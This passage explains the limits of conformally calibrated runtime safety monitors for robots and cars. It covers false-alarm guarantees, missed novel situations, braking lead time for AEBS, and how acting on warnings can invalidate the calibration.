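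The conformal threshold limits how often familiar runs trigger false alarms. It can't guarantee how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, because the calibration data contain none. Seo and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee zero failures. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unexpected visual distractions appear.

A warning also has to come early enough to act on. With AEBS brakes, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 2.5 seconds to stop, so a correct warning one second before a collision is too late to prevent it by braking alone. Predicting further ahead gives the car more time but makes the prediction less accurate. If the calibration data came from a car without a monitor, acting on warnings can invalidate the calibration, just as changing the controller can.
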